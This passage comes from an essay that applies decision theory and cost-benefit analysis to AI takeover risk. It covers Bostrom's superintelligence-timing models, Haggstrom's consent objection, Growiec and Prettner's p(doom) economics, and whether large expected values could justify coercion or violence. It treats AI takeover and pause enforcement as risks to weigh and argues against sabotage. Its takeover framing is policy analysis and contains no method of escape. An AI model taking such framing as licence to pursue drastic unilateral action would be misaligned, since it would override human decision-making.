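As Tarsney points out, this theory never recommends a stochastically dominated option. But long shots can still determine a decision, because the theory multiplies a cut in risk by roughly 1.8 and does not change N. If N has no limit, even the smallest cut can outweigh 200,000 lives.

### Care about making a difference

Many donors also dislike the thought that their money will probably achieve nothing. This caution is about the difference a person makes, whereas Buchak's theory is about how well the world goes.

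The same weighting can express it. The programme has a one in 100,000 chance of saving N lives and otherwise makes no difference, so squaring the chance gives it a value of 10^−10 × N. If the future holds 10^11 lives, the programme's expected value is 1 million lives, but its weighted value is only 10, compared with 200,000 for the alternative. There would have to be 2 × 10^15 lives at stake for the programme to match the alternative.

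The effect is much stronger if the programme might backfire. With a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by as much, it has a 6 in a million chance of saving the future and a 4 in a million chance of ruining it. Its expected value is positive, at 2 × 10^−6 × N, but someone who squares the chances gives more weight to the possible harm and values the programme at about −8 × 10^−6 × N. The larger the future, the worse the programme looks to this donor. But if the donor applied the same caution to how the world goes, the programme would have a positive value, because on balance it slightly raises the chance that humans keep control.

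A simple case shows how this attitude can lead you to choose a worse option. If a coin lands heads, 100 people will die, and if it lands tails, nobody will. You can reverse this, so that nobody dies on heads and 99 die on tails. Reversing it is clearly better, because the chance of disaster is the same and one fewer person would die. But you would have an even chance of having saved 100 people and an even chance of having killed 99. With squared weights, the value of your difference is −99 + 0.25 × 199, or about −49, so you refuse, choosing a stochastically dominated option to avoid the risk of doing harm yourself.

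Sharing the cost matters here too. Each of the million donors would square a chance of one in 100 billion. Their valuations would add up to 10^−16 × N, one millionth of the value a single foundation would assign to the same programme.

A defender may say that people are entitled to want their own lives to have helped someone. That seems reasonable for a person deciding how to spend a career or a salary, but it is a much weaker reason for a government or a large foundation, because the people these institutions are supposed to help have no reason to care who made the difference.

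### How the rules compare

The final table applies each rule to a billion-dollar programme that cuts the risk of takeover by one in 100, one in 100,000 or one in 100 billion. It assumes that a human-run future would hold 10^52 lives. If that future held only 10^16 lives, expected value would favour saving lives now in the last column, because a cut of one in 100 billion would save 100,000 people on average, fewer than the same money could save now.

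The rules give much more similar verdicts in the first column than in the last, so evidence about how much a programme lowers the risk could make the choice of rule less important. The main exception is that a donor who fears making things worse rejects the programme in every column.

| Rule | Cut of 10^−2 | Cut of 10^−5 | Cut of 10^−11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, no limit | Programme | Programme | Programme |
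| Bounded value, limit of a trillion, no lives elsewhere | Programme | Programme | Save lives now |
| Ignore chances of making a difference below one in a million | Programme | Programme | Save lives now |
| Ignore outcomes with a probability below one in a million | Programme | Programme | Programme |
| Stochastic dominance, background range of a billion lives | Programme | Either | Either |
| Stochastic dominance, background range of a trillion lives | Programme | Programme | Either |
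| Extra weight on the worst outcomes, r(p) = p² | Programme | Programme | Programme |
| Aversion to making no difference, r(p) = p², programme can't backfire | Programme | Programme | Programme |
| The same, but with a 40% chance that the programme raises the risk by as much | Save lives now | Save lives now | Save lives now |

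## Turn the result into a decision

Suppose a government could delay the first superintelligence by one year, and researchers would use the time to make a takeover less likely. An aligned superintelligence might cure most diseases, so many people could die because of the delay. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk and on whose lives count.

### What a year's delay costs

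For someone who values the far future, the main loss from delay is galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries out of reach. By a common estimate, each year of delay loses about one part in 10 billion of the resources humanity could otherwise use. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Even at nearly the speed of light, settlers could reach only galaxies now within about 16.5 billion light years, and that distance shrinks by about one light year for each year they wait. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion.

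If an AI-run future would be worth nothing, cutting takeover risk by roughly one in 5.5 billion offsets the loss from a year's delay. If it would be worth 80 per cent as much as the human-run one, the required cut is about one in a billion. Either way, almost any real progress on safety justifies a year's delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

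The answer is very different if only people now alive count. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If superintelligence would have saved them all, and a takeover would kill everyone, the year has to lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.25. Two of the smaller estimates of the future fall in between:

| What counts | Cost of a one-year delay | Cut in takeover risk that would repay it |
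|---|---|---|
| Every galaxy within reach | One part in 5.5 billion of the future | About one in 5.5 billion |
| 10^16 lives on Earth | 60 million deaths | About one in 170 million |
| 10^11 lives, under a constant risk of 10% a century | 60 million deaths | 0.06 percentage points |
| Only people now alive | 60 million deaths | 0.75 percentage points |

The 0.75 figure is crude. It assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end death everywhere as soon as it existed. The bar would be about half as high if the superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths in its first year, and twice as high if a takeover would kill half of humanity instead of everyone. The figure also counts the death of a 90-year-old this year as equal to the death of a child in a takeover, which is plausible only if new medicine would have given both of them centuries more.

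People who count distant future lives on one side of this comparison have to count them on the other side too. If 10^52 future lives are at stake, supporters of speed can argue that a year's delay forfeits about 2 × 10^42 of them, but they must also count the 10^47 expected lives saved by a one in 100,000 cut in takeover risk. Likewise, supporters of delay who count the lives that a takeover would prevent in the distant future must also count any lasting harm from the delay itself, for instance if the body that enforced it became a permanent world government.

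### Bostrom's case for launching fairly soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines the choice for people now alive in much more detail. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century if nothing changes.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine keeps everybody's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

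(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. That threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent. It also falls sharply for people who care more about the near future. Bostrom considers a discount of 3 per cent a year, which makes the 40 years worth about 18 undiscounted years and the 1,400 years worth about 33. The threshold is then 44 per cent, or 72 per cent if life after the launch is also twice as good.

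A risk below the threshold doesn't make it right to launch at once, because waiting may be better than either option. In Bostrom's next model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying. Without discounting, his formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched now | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
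| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 1.6 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

The wait is longest when progress is moderate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and the work is soon done if it is very fast. Launching after such a wait can still be extremely dangerous. After the 9.4-year wait, the remaining risk is about 19 per cent.

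The model seems to exaggerate the harm of a short delay. With a starting risk of 10 per cent, a one-year wait has to cut the risk by 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, about three times the crude figure of 0.75. The requirement is this high because Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. That would mean 200 million deaths in the coming year, but the real number is about 60 million, because most people are still fairly young. Using the real death rate for that year lowers the required cut to about 0.6 points.

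Bostrom points out that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Accounting for this by giving less weight to each additional year of life makes the best launch date later. He also finds that giving priority to the worst off makes it earlier, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A medical breakthrough would make waiting much less harmful. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence, a 50-year delay would do them less harm than a ten-year delay at present death rates. So someone who wants more time for safety work also has a reason to fund research on ageing.

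The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a sufficiently capable system and before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its help. He suggests weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fast progress, and much slower progress after that. With these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. He advises reaching that stage quickly and then moving slowly to full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). A year's delay today may therefore improve safety much less than a year's delay at that stage.

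He also models tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its true risk. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass such a test four times out of five, so the tests mainly catch the worst systems. They still help if the people in charge are willing to wait when a system fails.

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He leaves out future generations, digital minds and other matters that he considers important but harder to handle. Among other risks, a real pause could come too early and use up people's willingness to pause later, move the work to secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress could be dangerously fast afterward. He is least worried about a leading developer using its lead to pause, since that pause would end when a competitor caught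 up.

### Whether the patient has agreed to the surgery

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of recklessness. He thinks that restricting the analysis to existing people lets Bostrom disown the conclusion if anyone objects, and that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later. Bostrom does state the restriction, both in his subtitle and in the text. But people can easily repeat his surgery comparison and nautical slogan without it, so it is reasonable to worry about how policymakers might use them.

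Haggstrom's stronger objection is that even existing people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. He cares about future generations, and Bostrom's models leave that preference out. He guesses that if you offered an average person a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, they would think you were mad. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently if they were dying. But if he is roughly right, a calculation meant to serve existing people ignores much of what they want.

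One critic of Bostrom's paper showed this with two deals. In the first, there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, die and the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Everyone has the same life expectancy in both, and Bostrom's simple model treats them as equal. The second deal is appalling, yet many people would prefer it to the first because the survivors could have children and carry on human life. Anyone who prefers it for that reason gives some weight to people who don't exist yet.

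Giving future lives even a very small weight is enough to change the decision. Suppose someone counts each of 10^16 future lives as a millionth of a present one. Together they count as ten billion present lives, on top of the eight billion already at stake, and the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay falls from 0.75 percentage points to 0.33. With a weight of one in 10,000, it falls to 0.006 percentage points.

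Haggstrom also says that Bostrom ignores consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, but whoever launches a superintelligence puts everybody at risk, including people who haven't agreed. Haggstrom accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This would still leave a large minority facing a risk they had refused. Delay can also go against people's wishes, since a dying patient might gladly accept the risk of an early launch. But a developer who launches exposes people to a new danger, while a government that waits leaves them facing one they already had, and many people think the first needs much more justification.

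### The case for safety without astronomical numbers

Governments routinely use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have applied this approach to global catastrophes, and the economist Charles Jones has applied it to AI. A simplified version shows why the approach gives strong results even without counting future generations.

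Suppose the United States values preventing one death at 10 million dollars, roughly the figure its agencies use. If a takeover would kill everyone, cutting its probability by one in 100,000 would prevent about 3,400 deaths in expectation among 340 million Americans. That is worth 34 billion dollars, 34 times the cost of the hypothetical billion-dollar programme. The programme would still break even if it cut the probability by only one in 3.4 million.

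Yet the same programme would do less good than spending a billion dollars on saving lives in poor countries, which would save 200,000 people. Both results can be right, because a programme can be worth more than it costs, as in the American calculation, without being the best way to help people, as the comparison with malaria nets shows. A government that already spends millions of dollars to prevent a single death on its roads can't easily reject the programme on the ground that nets are cheaper unless it is prepared to buy the nets.

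The method is less reliable for large risks. At 10 million dollars a life, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each American, which is roughly a year of the country's output per person. People can't spend much more than they have, and the 10 million figure is estimated from their choices about far smaller risks. So the calculation is a good reason to spend a good deal more on safety, but a much weaker reason to spend any particular amount.

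### Why two similar-looking calculations disagree

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept for faster economic growth. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI kills humanity or permanently disempowers it.) Without advanced AI in charge of the economy, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year. With it, consumption might grow by 30 per cent a year, but the AI might also kill everyone at the start. The planner discounts future welfare by 3 per cent a year, so welfare a century from now counts only a twentieth as much as welfare today, and the distant future has almost no influence on the decision.

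The paper's planner would accept an extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent. (One sentence of the paper gives 0.0028 per cent, but its table and later discussion give 0.28.) The planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the AI took charge.

These results rest on a formula for the welfare that people get from consumption C:

u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

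C is consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, the level at which, in the formula, life is no better than death. The number θ measures risk aversion, and the higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, welfare is the logarithm of C, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When θ is above 1, welfare can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become.

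The published results are consistent with a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, which explains why the tolerable risk is so low. When θ is 1.5, the highest possible welfare is 2, and people today already have 1.99. Even unlimited wealth would raise their welfare by less than half of 1 per cent, while extinction would take away all of it. A rational planner would therefore accept only a small risk of extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth.

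Very few people live at anything like 47,000 times subsistence. The last column of this table repeats the calculation with consumption at 100 times subsistence:

| Risk aversion θ | Highest possible welfare | Tolerable risk, published | Tolerable risk if people start at 100 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No limit | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | No limit | 45% | 64% |
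| 1.5 | 2 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

The 0.28 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on the starting point, and a more realistic one makes it about 20 times higher. The effect of risk aversion depends on the starting point much less. In both columns, moving θ from 1 to 2 lowers the tolerable risk by a factor of more than 100. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour find them, but they admit it isn't clear whether the same values should apply to a gamble with the whole species.

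Bostrom's 97 per cent and Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 per cent both leave out astronomical stakes. The figures differ mainly because the models assume different benefits from AI. In Bostrom's model, people are going to die soon, and superintelligence gives them centuries of life. In Growiec and Prettner's, humanity lives on indefinitely without advanced AI, and AI only makes it richer. A person who already has plenty may gain little from more wealth but a great deal from a much longer life. Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* supports this explanation. According to Bostrom's summary, it finds that the amount of AI risk worth running depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality.

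With θ at 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts some risk but would still give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. They add that even the very low estimate of the AI researcher Yann LeCun would justify giving up at least 10 per cent, but their calculation assumes a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 per cent chance after 50 years, once AI is in charge. LeCun's overall estimate is below 0.01 per cent, largely because he doubts that AI will ever be in charge. The paper makes a good case that the world spends too little on safety, but it doesn't show that LeCun's own beliefs would justify giving up a tenth of all consumption.

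### What large expected values can justify

If 10^52 lives are at stake, cutting the risk by one in 10^20 saves 10^32 lives in expectation, far more than the eight billion people now alive. Someone who always maximized expected value could apparently justify lying, coercion or mass murder for a minute gain in safety. Any view that lets a large enough benefit outweigh serious harm has this problem to some degree, including one that counts only present people. Astronomical stakes make it much worse, because every harm on a human scale is negligible by comparison.

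One reply is that morality limits what people may do to others, even for a very good cause. Killing to prevent a takeover can be wrong even if preventing it is enormously important, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to provide organs for five. But many people who accept such limits think they give way in an emergency, such as when killing one person is the only way to save a million. With 10^52 lives in the calculation, almost any situation would count as an emergency. To avoid that conclusion, a defender of the limits can say that they are absolute, or that only saving people who would otherwise be killed can override them. The second option seems more plausible, because a murder victim has a complaint against the murderer that a person who never comes to exist does not have.

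Expected value also gives strong reasons against violence. People who have convinced themselves that the future depends on their committing a crime are probably wrong about the facts, the consequences or both. Suppose a violent plan has a 30 per cent chance of lowering the risk of takeover by one in a million and a 70 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, because the violence would discredit people who worry about AI and drive development into secret military projects. On average the plan raises the risk by four in 10 million, and the more lives are at stake, the worse it becomes. One way that campaigning for a pause could backfire, according to Bostrom, is that some supporters might turn violent and make sensible policy impossible.

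Errors are more likely to cause harm when each group acts on its own judgement. Suppose ten groups consider the same drastic act, which would be a mistake, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It gives each group a reason to wait until others agree, especially if others have looked at the same evidence and held back.

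AI companies face the same problem. If ten of them could launch a superintelligence, the one that most underestimates the danger may decide for everybody. Growiec and Prettner argue that the decision may fall to a few executives or political leaders who are far less risk-averse than most people, and who may feel that competition leaves them no choice. Anyone who worries that large expected values could be used to excuse sabotage should worry at least as much that they could be used to excuse launching early for the sake of a glorious future.

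None of this rules out coercion by law. An agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle, would force companies to stop, but it would do so openly, and voters, courts or the governments themselves could change it. The danger is enforcement powerful enough to escape those checks. Bostrom warns that a control system built to enforce a pause could push the world in a totalitarian direction. For someone who counts the far future, even a small chance of permanent totalitarianism could cancel the benefit of the pause.

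### Do calls for caution need the far future?

Several prominent calls for caution would still hold without astronomical stakes. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on developing advanced AI because they think building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. At a 99 per cent risk, launching now is a bad bet even in Bostrom's simplest model. Haggstrom cares about future generations, but he also mentions that he is 58 and would like to live to 65, and his demand for consent concerns people alive today. Growiec and Prettner give the distant future almost no weight and still call for much more spending on safety.

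The far future matters most to the decision when the risk is fairly low and the delay is long. If the risk of takeover is 1 per cent and only present people count, removing the risk completely is worth a delay of about 16 months, using the crude figure of 0.75 percentage points a year. If every galaxy within reach counts, removing the same risk is worth a delay of about 55 million years.
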